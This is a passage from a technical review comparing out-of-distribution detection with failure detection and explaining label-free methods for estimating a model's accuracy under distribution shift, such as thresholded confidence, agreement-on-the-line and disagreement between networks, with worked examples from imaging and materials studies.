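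Li and colleagues judge these results by where each input came from, but an evaluator interested in accuracy would sometimes judge them differently. Low confidence on a photograph of several objects is a fault in an OOD detector, but it may be a useful warning that the network's answer won't match the recorded label. They also tested a language model that classifies pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A detector using confidence scores accepted over 95% of pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of those pairs correctly, and accepting correct answers isn't a failure if the goal is to judge accuracy. The dogs are a failure by either standard, because the network can only label them as cats, trucks or airplanes.

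The popular remedies have drawbacks. In outlier exposure, developers train the network to have low confidence on a collection of unusual images. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the detection of most unknown classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in appearance and still belonged to known classes. Another remedy measures how much plausible versions of a model disagree, on the theory that they will disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. But more training data makes these versions agree on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and in a test with three ImageNet classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

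Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between detecting a change in the inputs and making the network robust to it. Developers deliberately train networks to give the same output for a noisy image as for a clean one, so a detector that uses those outputs will miss the noise. This is a failure of OOD detection, but the detector's score is still a correct proxy for accuracy if the network's answer is still right.

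### Ordinary errors and unknown classes

If uncertainty tracks likely error more closely than it tracks an image's origin, confidence scores should do better when graded on errors. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found this in a comparison on one ImageNet network in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. They measured the share of OOD images that each score accepts when it accepts 95% of source images. When they counted every source image as one the detector should accept, the maximum softmax probability was 27.54% worse than GradNorm, a method based on the network's gradients. When they counted only the source images that the network had classified correctly, it was 16.55% better than GradNorm.

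The ranking reversed because the usual test penalises a detector for flagging a misclassified source image. A detector that gives such images low scores needs a lower threshold to accept 95% of the source data, so it also accepts more OOD images. Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluation on 45 classifiers and 8 test datasets, and concluded that the simple baseline was comparable to newer methods and sometimes better.

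Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Their OOD images came from eight datasets, from photographs of similar but unknown categories to handwritten digits and synthetic images. They report detailed results for three scores: the maximum softmax probability; KNN, the distance to the nearest training images in feature space; and GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations across many layers. The table gives AUROCs for telling each pair of groups apart.

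| Score | Correct and wrong source images | Correct source images and OOD images | Wrong source images and OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM's results are the clearest evidence that OOD detection and failure detection are separate abilities. GRAM detects unknown classes well, but on familiar classes it is no better than chance at finding the network's errors, which an evaluator could not tell from its OOD results alone.

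Researchers disagree about how to judge the last column. Krumpl and colleagues want a detector to separate OOD images from all source images, including wrongly classified ones, so GRAM's equal scores count as robustness and the maximum softmax probability's drop to 0.677 counts as a weakness. Zhu and colleagues would reject both OOD images and wrongly classified source images, so the detector doesn't need to tell them apart. If the aim is to withhold wrong answers, Zhu and colleagues are right, and the columns that matter are the two that compare correct answers with something else. The maximum softmax probability leads in both. Yet when Krumpl and colleagues ranked all 21 methods on ordinary OOD detection, GRAM came second and the maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked methods.

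Defenders of OOD detection can argue that unknown classes need their own test. Any label a model gives to an input from an unknown class is wrong, so rejecting the input always prevents an error and never discards a correct output. Tests of failure detection often include only familiar classes, so a method could pass them and still assign a confident label to every unknown object. Guérin and colleagues concede this point and recommend adding OOD images to these tests, which they say researchers rarely do.

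This reply is sound. It supports including unknown classes in the test and, where the network is confidently wrong about them, adding a detector that doesn't rely on confidence. The striped textures are such a case for logit scores. But the reply doesn't support replacing measured error with an OOD score alone, because the network still makes errors on familiar classes, and these dominate when unknown objects are rare. It also doesn't apply to images of familiar classes that merely look different, where a rejection may discard a correct answer.

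### Detection quality and the accuracy of the model

Researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A buyer choosing among several models might hope the reverse also holds, so that the model whose unusual inputs are easiest to detect is the most accurate. The 56 networks differ only in their training, so they allow a cleaner test of this connection than most earlier work, which compared networks of different designs and sizes.

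Krumpl and colleagues found that detection performance, averaged over detectors, improves with accuracy and then declines slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (76.19% on ImageNet), −0.082 from that accuracy upward, and 0.04 across all networks. Most of the networks in the rising part were trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which lowers their accuracy. The decline is too small to show that accurate models are bad at detection. For most practical purposes, a buyer comparing good models would learn almost nothing about their accuracy from how well they detect OOD images.

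The decline seems to come from the training methods that produce the highest accuracy. Some of them blend pairs of training images and their labels, which discourages extreme outputs. Krumpl and colleagues report that this compresses the feature space and narrows the range of the largest logits, so source and OOD images overlap more. Detectors that rely on unusually large activations decline most. The SCALE and ReAct detectors declined markedly, while the GRAM detector barely declined.

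They also estimated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each possible cause. The type of OOD dataset accounted for 34% and the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector contributed alone. A detector's published result usually comes from one standard network, so it is a poor guide to how the detector will perform on a network trained differently.

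These correlations use accuracy on source images. The OOD images all belong to unknown classes, so every network's accuracy on them is zero. The study therefore doesn't show whether detection quality could rank models by their accuracy on shifted images from known classes. The networks all share one design, except in a preliminary check on vision transformers, which gave similar results.

### Harmful shifts and easily detected shifts

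For an evaluator who wants to know whether an existing model will remain accurate on new data, the useful comparison is between different shifts in the data. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with models that use CT scans to predict how long patients with head and neck cancer will survive or remain free of a recurrence. The researchers used scans from 2,366 patients and studied four scanner settings that affect how an image looks: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For each setting, they trained on scans from the more common range and tested on 100 scans from that range and 100 from the other. They trained a separate model for each of the 16 combinations of the four settings and four predicted outcomes.

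They measured accuracy by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model assigns the higher risk to the patient who has the event first. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HazardDev, one of their own detectors, was the most successful on average. For each time interval, the model predicts a hazard, the probability of the event for a patient who has not had it yet. HazardDev adds up the differences between a patient's predicted hazards and the average hazards in the training data.

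In the table, the first number in each cell is HazardDev's AUROC for telling the two groups of scans apart, and the second is the loss in C-index.

| Outcome (time free of) | Pixel spacing | Exposure time | Slice thickness | Tube current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.604 / 0.049 | 0.624 / 0.040 | 0.542 / 0.001 | 0.580 / 0.061 |
| Local recurrence | 0.608 / 0.126 | 0.646 / 0.046 | 0.535 / 0.051 | 0.553 / 0.137 |
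| Regional recurrence | 0.606 / 0.027 | 0.598 / 0.202 | 0.523 / 0.163 | 0.550 / 0.053 |
| Distant recurrence | 0.539 / 0.032 | 0.646 / 0.299 | 0.534 / 0.046 | 0.520 / 0.112 |

The clearest example is the column for exposure time, where HazardDev detected the change about equally well for all four outcomes (AUROCs between 0.598 and 0.646), but the loss in C-index ranged from 0.040 to 0.299. A change in slice thickness was almost undetectable for the model of regional recurrence (AUROC 0.523), yet that model's C-index fell by 0.163.

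Across all 16 combinations, Zhao and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.258 and a rank correlation of 0.050 between HazardDev's AUROC and the loss. The two figures differ because Pearson correlation measures linear relations and is sensitive to extreme values. Without the largest loss, which was for distant recurrence under a change in exposure time, the Pearson correlation would be about −0.08. They also found no reliable relation for the two other detectors they examined, one of which was the maximum softmax probability.

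Both quantities are noisy, which weakens this evidence. With 100 scans in each group, an AUROC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.04, while the 16 values differ by at most 0.13. The losses are even less certain for rare outcomes. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, so a test group of 100 would contain about six. Noise of this size can hide a real relation. Even if the 16 combinations were independent, a 95% interval around the correlation of 0.258 would run from roughly −0.27 to 0.67, which is consistent with either a moderate correlation or none.

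Positive and negative differences cancel in HazardDev's sum, so the score is high when the model predicts more risk than average. This helps when a change in scanning raises the predicted risk, as Zhao and colleagues found for overall survival when pixel spacing or exposure time changed. But a very sick patient scanned in the usual way would also get a high score, even if the scan and the prediction were both fine.

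Detectors designed for classification did worse, and some ranked the scans backwards. The energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41 for overall survival, so it usually rated familiar scans as more unusual. In a classifier, a large logit is evidence for a class, but in these survival models the logits describe risk over time, and the models gave familiar scans more negative values. A score that works well on photographs can therefore rank inputs backwards when the model's task changes.

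*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a larger study, found a stronger connection between out-of-distribution scores and model errors. It tested neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index or stiffness, from their atomic structure. To create a shift, the researchers divided the materials by a chemical or structural feature, such as whether they contain an oxide or have a cubic crystal structure, then trained the networks on the larger group and tested them on both. Five properties, four network designs and 15 such divisions gave 264 usable settings.

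Detection was close to chance. None of the 15 detectors had a median AUROC more than 0.01 away from 0.5, and the best average, for a score based on the angle between feature vectors (cosine similarity), was 0.531. The averages conceal some variation between settings, however, and Yu and colleagues asked whether detection was better where the model did worse. They fitted the line

AUROC = α + β · log₁₀(target error / source error)

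where error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true property. A positive slope β means that detectors do better on more harmful shifts, and R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that the line accounts for. They fitted it to all 264 settings and to the 153 in which the target error was higher than the source error.

| Detector | β, all settings | R² | β, higher target error | R² |
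|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.322 | 0.27 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.228 | 0.23 | 0.309 | 0.21 |
| Isolation forest | 0.160 | 0.21 | 0.185 | 0.15 |
| ViM | 0.184 | 0.19 | 0.230 | 0.15 |
| Linear classifier given OOD labels | 0.321 | 0.13 | 0.745 | 0.38 |
| Neural network given OOD labels | 0.361 | 0.15 | 0.795 | 0.40 |

The isolation forest scores an input by how easily random cuts separate it from the rest, and ViM here measures the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. For cosine similarity, each doubling of the error is associated with an AUROC about 0.10 higher over all settings and 0.18 higher over the 153. More harmful shifts were therefore easier to detect on average, but the line for the best detector leaves 73% of the variation unexplained over all settings and 55% over the 153.

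The weaker of those results matters more to an evaluator, because selecting the 153 settings requires knowing that the error rose, which is what a proxy would have to reveal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the analysis as an after-the-fact explanation that can't show in advance whether detection will work. In the remaining 111 settings, 42% of the total, the model did no worse on the test materials even though they differed from the training materials by design.

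Yu and colleagues also found that, for three of the five properties, even a classifier trained with labels showing which materials were OOD could not use the network's features to distinguish them from the in-distribution materials. The chemical compositions of the two groups sometimes differed substantially. They suggest that a network can predict stiffness from coarse information such as density and average bond strength, and so discards the finer details that distinguish the groups. A detector that relies on the network's features cannot detect such shifts, whether or not the error changes.

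### AUROC and the average score

Both studies relate the loss in performance to a detector's AUROC, but someone monitoring a deployed model would more likely watch the average OOD score or the share of inputs above a threshold, which can behave differently from the AUROC. Suppose a model's source inputs have scores between 1 and 2, inputs at one new site have scores between 3 and 4, and inputs at another have scores between 8 and 9. The AUROC is 1 at both new sites because every new input scores higher than every source input, but the average score is much higher at the second site. If the model stays accurate at the first site and fails at the second, the average score could show this difference, unlike the AUROC.

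Conversely, if a tenth of a site's scans were badly corrupted and scored 100, while the rest looked like source data, the average score would rise steeply but the AUROC would be only 0.55.

Neither study follows one model across many target datasets. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each scanner setting and outcome, and Yu and colleagues trained new networks for each division of the materials, so their correlations reflect differences between models and tasks as well as between shifts. Shift-level validity concerns a single model, and a fixed model's average OOD score may follow its accuracy more closely than these results suggest. For example, accuracy on the brightened photographs fell at every step, from 93.7% to 37.9%, so any score that rose with brightness would rank those four datasets perfectly. But the same score might rise just as much for a colour change that doesn't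 reduce accuracy, so a convincing test needs several kinds of shift as well as several degrees of one.

### Weighing detection by its effect on performance

One way to measure a detector's value directly is to let the model abstain on the inputs that the detector rates as most unusual and see how much the error on the remaining inputs falls. Yu and colleagues did this and scored each detector on a scale where 0 means abstaining at random and 1 means abstaining on the worst predictions first. The detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37, which is far from ideal but clearly better than random. The same detectors were close to chance at telling the groups of materials apart, so their AUROC for OOD inputs alone would have suggested that they were useless.

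Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the same principle to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They keep apart three kinds of monitor that the literature often runs together, and connect them in series:

- One monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the range of approaches for which engineers designed the system.
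- Another compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with their usual ranges in the training data. This is the only one that Dario and colleagues call an OOD monitor, because it does not involve the network.
- The last examines the network's logits using the box method, with boxes drawn only around correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommended. Its purpose is failure detection.

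Most published OOD detectors belong with the last monitor in this classification, since they use the network's features or outputs. An alarm from one may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary image, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The runway data also show that being similar to the training data differs from being within the intended conditions. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were within the specified range of approaches, and Dario and colleagues removed the others before training. For testing, they used 2,212 images of 79 other runways and made 15 altered versions of each image by applying five kinds of degradation, including fog, blur and noise, at three strengths. The position monitor cannot detect these alterations because they don't change the aircraft's recorded position.

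They then judge every monitor by its effect on the network's errors. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place, and a box is right only if the area it shares with the true one is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. The three measures are Safety Gain, the benefit from the errors a monitor stops; Residual Hazard, the danger from those it lets through; and Availability Cost, the harm done by rejecting good outputs. These can't be calculated from AUROC alone. The perfect detector from the brightness example has an AUROC of 1, but for every 100 original images and 100 images at three times the normal brightness, it would stop about 45 errors, let 6 through and discard 55 correct answers.

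Such counts treat all errors alike, which is too crude for a task like outlining a tumour, where a result can be slightly or badly wrong. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2023) proposes a metric called Expected Performance Drop, which weights each image by how much the downstream model's performance falls on it. The metric doesn't require a strict division between source and OOD images, so researchers don't have to decide, for example, how bright an image must be to count as OOD.

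Suppose 100 unusual scans include 80 with slightly different contrast, on which the model's score drops by 0.01, and 20 with metal implants, on which it drops by 0.50. A detector that flags only the 80 contrast scans finds 80% of the unusual scans, but the scans it misses contribute an average loss of 20 × 0.50 / 100 = 0.10 per scan. A detector that flags only the 20 implant scans finds 20% of the unusual scans, and those it misses contribute 80 × 0.01 / 100 = 0.008. The usual test ranks detectors by the share of unusual scans they find, so it ranks the first one higher even though the loss from its missed scans is more than twelve times as large.

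Weighting by performance requires labels for the test scans, and the weights are specific to one model. A more robust model might perform just as well on scans with implants, in which case the same detector would prevent almost no harm. The result also depends on the mix of shifts in the benchmark, so a detector that did well on implants and contrast changes could still miss the shifts that cause errors at another hospital.

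## How proxies designed to estimate accuracy work

An OOD score measures how unusual inputs are, in units with no fixed relation to accuracy. An accuracy estimator predicts a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data. Most estimators start from the model's accuracy on labelled source data and adjust it by something observable in the target data, such as a drop in the model's confidence. The adjustment is correct only if that quantity relates to errors on the target data as it did on the source data. No such relation holds under every shift, so an evaluator has to know what each method assumes will stay the same.

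### Difference of confidences

The simplest estimate is the model's mean confidence on the target data, which equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated there. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers commonly apply temperature scaling first. They divide all the logits by one constant, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. They choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on labelled source data.

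Difference of confidences uses the source data again, to remove whatever overconfidence remains:

estimated accuracy on Q = accuracy on P + (mean confidence on Q − mean confidence on P)

Suppose a model is 92% accurate on source data, and its mean confidence falls from 0.95 there to 0.85 on the target data. Subtracting this 10-point drop from the source accuracy gives an estimated target accuracy of 82%. Mean confidence alone would give 85%, because it includes the three points by which the model was overconfident on the source data.

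The method requires the model's overconfidence to be the same on the source and target data. If the model's true accuracy on the target data were 70%, its overconfidence would have grown from three points to 15, and the estimate would be 12 points too high. Garg and colleagues consider such a change normal, because networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on data from elsewhere. The estimate can also rise when accuracy falls. In the earlier example, accuracy dropped from 90% to 70% while mean confidence rose from 0.94 to 0.96, so difference of confidences would give an estimate of 92%.

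An evaluator with labels from a few other shifts can fit a line that relates changes in confidence to changes in accuracy, instead of assuming that the two change by the same amount. Garg and colleagues tried this with a classifier that sorts living things into 17 broad classes. They fitted the line on images that looked different from the training data but showed the same kinds of animal, then applied it to kinds the classifier had not seen within those 17 classes. The line reduced the estimate's average error from 24 percentage points to 13, which is still far too large for most safety decisions.

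### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own estimator, average thresholded confidence, counts the inputs whose confidence reaches a threshold instead of averaging confidence. The evaluator chooses the threshold so that the share of source inputs with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on the source data. The estimated accuracy is the share of target inputs with confidence at or above the threshold.

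Ten labelled source scans and ten unlabelled target scans are enough to show the procedure:

| Scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Model correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Target confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

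The model is wrong on two of the ten source scans, so two of the ten must have confidence below the threshold. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.77 works, such as 0.70. Five of the target scans have confidence above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

The other estimators give quite different results for the same scans. Mean confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.74, which gives an accuracy estimate of 74%, and difference of confidences gives 69%. Average thresholded confidence changes more here because many scans fall below the threshold. A scan whose confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.65 is no longer counted, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 has no effect.

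The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the model is wrong on source scan 6, which is above the threshold, and right on source scan 9, which is below it. The two mistakes cancel. In general,

accuracy on Q − estimate = share of Q correct but below t − share of Q wrong but above t

The choice of t makes the two shares equal on the source data, and the estimate is exact if they remain equal on the target data. Even a badly calibrated model can meet this condition. But the estimate will be too high if the shift produces many confident errors.

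Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a simple case where a model has learned a shortcut. In an X-ray version of their setting, a model adds up two pieces of evidence. The appearance of the lungs always favours the right diagnosis, with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 9 points. A marker on the film counts for 3 points and usually favours the right diagnosis, but sometimes the wrong one. The model's answer depends on whether the total is positive or negative, and its confidence grows with the size of the total.

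When the marker is misleading, the total in favour of the right diagnosis lies between −2 and 6, and the model is wrong on a quarter of these scans. If the confidence threshold is set at totals of −1 and 1, a quarter of these scans also fall below it. Scans with a helpful marker have totals of at least 4, so the model classifies them all correctly and they are all above the threshold. If the marker misleads on 20% of source scans, the error rate and the share of scans below the threshold are both 5%. If it misleads on 60% of target scans, both rise to 15%, so the estimated accuracy of 85% matches the true accuracy.

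Garg and colleagues also describe how this estimate can fail. Suppose the evidence from the lungs is weaker at the new hospital, with a strength between 1 and 3. The total is then between −2 and 0 whenever the marker is misleading, so the model is wrong on all of those scans, but only half of them fall below the threshold. The model's accuracy would be 40%, but the estimate would be 70%.

The evaluator can replace confidence with negative entropy, Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which uses the probabilities of all the classes. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum probability, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second counts as less certain. With two classes, both measures put the inputs in the same order, so the estimate is the same. Temperature scaling doesn't change the estimate with two classes either, but it can change the order when there are more.

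### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Estimators based on confidence depend on how reliable one model's confidence scores are. Another approach uses regularities across many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracies on source and target data. For many shifts, plotting target accuracy against source accuracy put the models almost exactly on a straight line. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, a line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

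The points fit a line much better after a change of scale called the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. It converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve has that proportion of its area to the left. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b

An evaluator who knew the slope a and the intercept b could turn any model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. Fitting them directly requires the target accuracies of several models, and therefore labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, for many pairs of networks on both source and target data. On shifts where the accuracies lay on a line,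 the agreements did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on P) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the evaluator can fit this line and use it to convert source accuracy into an estimate of accuracy on the new data. On CIFAR-10.1, the line for agreement has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 90% source accuracy has a transformed accuracy of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 81.4%. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

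The method needs several models because each pair gives only one point, and one point doesn't determine a line. Three models form three pairs, which is enough to fit a line and leave one point to check it, but a convincing check takes many more points.

This simple version gives the same target estimate to any two models with the same source accuracy, even if one of them behaves strangely on the target data. Baek and colleagues therefore developed another version that uses each model's own agreement with the others. Write A for a model's transformed accuracy and G for the transformed agreement of a pair. For models 1 and 2, the two line equations combine to give

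½ (A₁ + A₂) on Q = G₁₂ on Q + a · [½ (A₁ + A₂) on P − G₁₂ on P]

The evaluator can calculate the right side of the equation for each pair of models. Suppose it is 1.0 for models 1 and 2, 0.9 for models 1 and 3, and 0.8 for models 2 and 3. The only solution is transformed accuracies of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, which correspond to accuracies of about 86%, 82% and 76%. Two models would give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three.

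An evaluator with only one model may not need to train dozens of others. Baek and colleagues also tried saving copies of a single network at intervals during training and treating them as separate models. The resulting estimates differed from the true accuracies by an average of 2.2 points for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points for ImageNetV2, a similar re-creation of the ImageNet test set. But only whoever trained the model, or someone they give the saved copies to, can use this method. A hospital that buys a finished product would not usually have the copies.

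### When the line fails

Source and target accuracies don't always lie on a line. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images used to test tumour recognition. Its target data come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital, so source accuracy is almost useless there for choosing a model.

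*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. This can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and the inputs have nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class. An evaluator who then chose the model with the highest source accuracy would get one of the least accurate models on the target data.

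Agreement-on-the-line has one main advantage: an evaluator can check for some of these failures without labels. On Camelyon17, a line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy, so the poor fit for agreement correctly indicated a poor fit for accuracy. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern on images from wildlife cameras. Difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence have no comparable check.

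A bad fit is a useful warning, but a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, both lines fit almost perfectly, but the slope is 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy. For a network with 90% source accuracy, the agreement line gives a target accuracy of 80% and the accuracy line gives 76%. An evaluator without labels would see only the agreement line, so they could not detect this gap or a change in which labels are correct.

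No one has proved why the two lines should match, and Baek and colleagues found that they match only for neural networks. In one of their tests, on images obscured by fog, the accuracies of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models fell on the same line as those of the networks, but the agreements between pairs of these models fell on different lines. The evaluator therefore has to use neural networks for the comparison and assume that the pattern seen in past shifts will hold in the new one.

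### When disagreement equals error

A more direct method needs only two networks and fits no line. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same design and the same training images, but with different random starting points or a different order of images. They found that the networks disagreed with each other about as often as each was wrong:

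estimated error on Q = share of Q on which the two networks disagree

Two networks' disagreement rate doesn't have to match their error rate. Networks that are each wrong on 34% of inputs could agree on every input, if they make identical mistakes, or disagree on 68%, if they are never wrong on the same input. In one experiment with CIFAR-10, though, the two rates were close. Networks with different starting points had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When the training images also differed, the average error was 33.6% and the networks disagreed on 34.8% of images.

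Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration condition described earlier. On scans where 80% of the networks answer "pneumonia", for example, two randomly chosen networks disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If 80% of those scans do show pneumonia, as the condition requires, a randomly chosen network is also wrong 32% of the time. If only 60% do, it is wrong 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% of the time.

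The average error and the average disagreement provably differ by no more than the group's calibration error. Calibration error is the gap between the share of networks that choose a class and how often that class is correct, added up over all levels of support for a class. For the networks with different starting points, the calibration error was 0.098 but error and disagreement differed by only 0.030, so the bound is loose. Calculating it for new data also requires labels.

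Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a collection that adds ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The networks were markedly worse calibrated on this collection. Even so, error rose almost linearly as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and the gap between error and disagreement levelled off. Disagreement may therefore track error better than the theory explains, but an evaluator cannot tell from this result when it will stop doing so.

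Results were mixed for larger changes in style. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. A developer couldn't have identified these exceptions from the disagreement figure alone, though they might well have expected trouble with those pairings.

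### Transport distance between labels

A model that predicts one class far too often can still have high confidence and low disagreement. Confidence optimal transport tries to detect this problem by comparing the model's outputs with the class frequencies in the source data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten estimators, describes it as the Wasserstein distance between the predicted labels on the target data and the true labels on source validation data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

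To calculate it, the evaluator gives every target input a provisional label, in the same proportions as the labels in the source data, and makes the total cost as low as possible. If the cost of giving input x the label k is the probability that the model withheld from that class, then

estimated error on Q = minimum over labelings of the average of 1 − p_k(x)

Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and the model gives four target scans pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The model labels all four as pneumonia, with a mean confidence of 0.75. To match the source frequencies, the method must label two scans as pneumonia and two as healthy. It chooses the labels with the lowest average mismatch, where a label's mismatch is one minus the probability the model gives it. It therefore labels the first two scans as pneumonia, with mismatches of 0.1 and 0.2, and the other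 two as healthy, with mismatches of 0.7 and 0.6. The average mismatch is 0.4, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

If two of the four patients have pneumonia, the model's accuracy is 50%, and the transport estimate is closer to it than mean confidence is. But if the new hospital is in an epidemic and all four patients have pneumonia, the model is right every time and the estimate is 40 points too low. The method therefore depends on stable class frequencies, and label shift changes them. An evaluator could substitute frequencies estimated under the label-shift assumption, but the accuracy estimate would then also depend on that assumption.

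With this cost, the transport estimate of accuracy cannot exceed mean confidence, because the lowest-cost label for any input is the model's own answer, and changing answers to match the source proportions can only add cost. The estimate equals mean confidence when the model's answers already occur in those proportions.

A variant applies a threshold to the individual costs instead of averaging them. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four scans would count as errors and the estimate would be 50%. As with average thresholded confidence, the estimate depends on how many inputs cross the threshold, not on how far each one moves.

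### Scores that rise with accuracy

Only a few of the ten methods that Yu and colleagues compare estimate accuracy itself. Most produce a score that should rise with accuracy, so they could help rank models or datasets but not check a model against a safety limit.

One example is the nuclear norm, which is higher when predictions are both confident and varied. The evaluator puts the model's class probabilities in a matrix with one row per input and adds up its singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each independent direction. For two inputs and two classes, the nuclear norm is 2 if the model confidently predicts a different class for each input, 1.41 if it confidently predicts the same class for both, and 1 if it gives each class 50% for both inputs. Like the transport distance, this kind of score can mislead when most of the target data belong to one class.

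Other methods in the benchmark use different signs of poor performance. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often the model's answer stays the same after a small change to the input. The dispersion score measures how far apart inputs assigned to different classes lie in the model's feature space. Meta-distribution energy takes a quantity based on the energy score from OOD detection and averages it over a whole dataset, so it tests whether a novelty measure can track accuracy for datasets rather than single inputs.

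### Correcting confidence with distance

Novelty scores can also correct accuracy estimates based on confidence. Confidence mainly reflects how clearly an input belongs to one class rather than another, so a model can give a confident answer for a scan far from everything in its training data. Average thresholded confidence would count that answer as correct.

A distance check removes such inputs from the count. The evaluator calculates d(x), the average distance from the input's feature vector to its nearest neighbours in the training data (for example, the nearest 25). A limit r is set so that 99% of source validation inputs lie within it. Then

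estimated accuracy on Q = share of Q with confidence of at least t and d(x) no greater than r

In the table of ten scans, five target scans passed the confidence threshold. If two of those five lie beyond the distance limit, the estimate falls from 50% to 30%. If a scan with a confidence of 0.55 also lies beyond the limit, the estimate stays at 30%, because that scan already counted as an error. Some classes vary more than others, so the evaluator can set a separate limit for each predicted class that has enough source examples.

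The same check can be added to estimates based on disagreement between two networks. An input counts as correctly classified only if both networks give the same answer and the input lies close to the training data. This helps when the networks have learned the same features from the same images and so make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input.

Distance is more useful combined with confidence than alone because it doesn't have to estimate the model's overall error rate. Confidence provides the estimate for familiar scans, and distance changes the count only for scans that are unfamiliar but confidently classified. On data like the source data, about 1% of inputs lie beyond the distance limit, so the check lowers the accuracy estimate by about one percentage point at most.

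The distance check can only lower an estimate, which is usually the right direction, since average thresholded confidence overstated accuracy in most of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests. The check should matter most for new subpopulations, where Garg and colleagues found larger errors. Across four collections of images, their estimator's average error was 4 to 10 points when the target images showed the same subpopulations as the training data, and 7 to 18 points when they showed new ones.

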